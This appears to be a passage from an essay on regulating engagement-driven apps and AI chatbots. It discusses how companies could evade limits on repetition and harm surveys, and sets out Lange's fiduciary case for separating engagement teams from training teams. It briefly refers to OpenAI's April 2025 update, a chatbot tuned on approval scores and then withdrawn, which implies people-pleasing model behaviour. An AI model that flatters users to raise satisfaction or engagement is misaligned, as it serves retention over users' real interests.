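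Limits on repetition have the same weakness. If a regulator allowed no more than five dieting videos in a row, an app could insert a cat video after every fifth, and 250 of every 300 videos would still be about dieting. A cap on illness among users would be harder to meet with superficial changes, but the company might discourage its most troubled users from answering the survey, or push them towards another app it owns. To prevent this, an independent researcher would have to choose whom to survey and keep following people who leave. Even then, a disorder that takes months to develop will appear in the figures only after people are ill.

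The rules work better together. A regulator could ban a specific term in the formula for minors based on existing evidence, require the company to test a replacement, and then measure harm to see whether the ban reduced it.

### Separating the people who want engagement from the people who train

A regulator could also control who chooses the formula rather than the formula itself. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers owe duties like those of a trustee to people who come to rely on an AI assistant over a long period. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because her own interest has compromised her judgment. By the same reasoning, a developer that lets its interest in retaining users shape training has wronged them before any of them is harmed. A regulator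 applying this standard would need evidence about the company's decisions but would not need to show injury.

Lange would separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that control training, evaluation and when a chatbot intervenes. Independent reviewers would check the training against users' interests, and the company would record its reasons for decisions that affect them.

Lange treats approval objectives more leniently than engagement objectives. Satisfaction scores measure users' interests imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the scores are misleading and leaves them in place because correcting them would reduce engagement. On that view, OpenAI's April 2025 update looks more like incompetence than disloyalty, since the company withdrew it within days.

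A company could comply formally and change very little. The chief executive would still supervise both teams and could judge the training team by the company's growth. The engagement team could also design a "helpfulness" score that also predicts return visits and present it as neutral. Lange concedes that separation may fail because the engagement metric is so closely tied to what the company optimises. Lange concludes that the company must stop the conflicted activity if it can neither remove the conflict nor stop it from influencing decisions. A legislature would probably hesitate to require this without evidence of harm. A more modest rule could require the engagement team to request reward changes in writing and the training team to record its answers, so that an investigator could later see who wanted each change and why.
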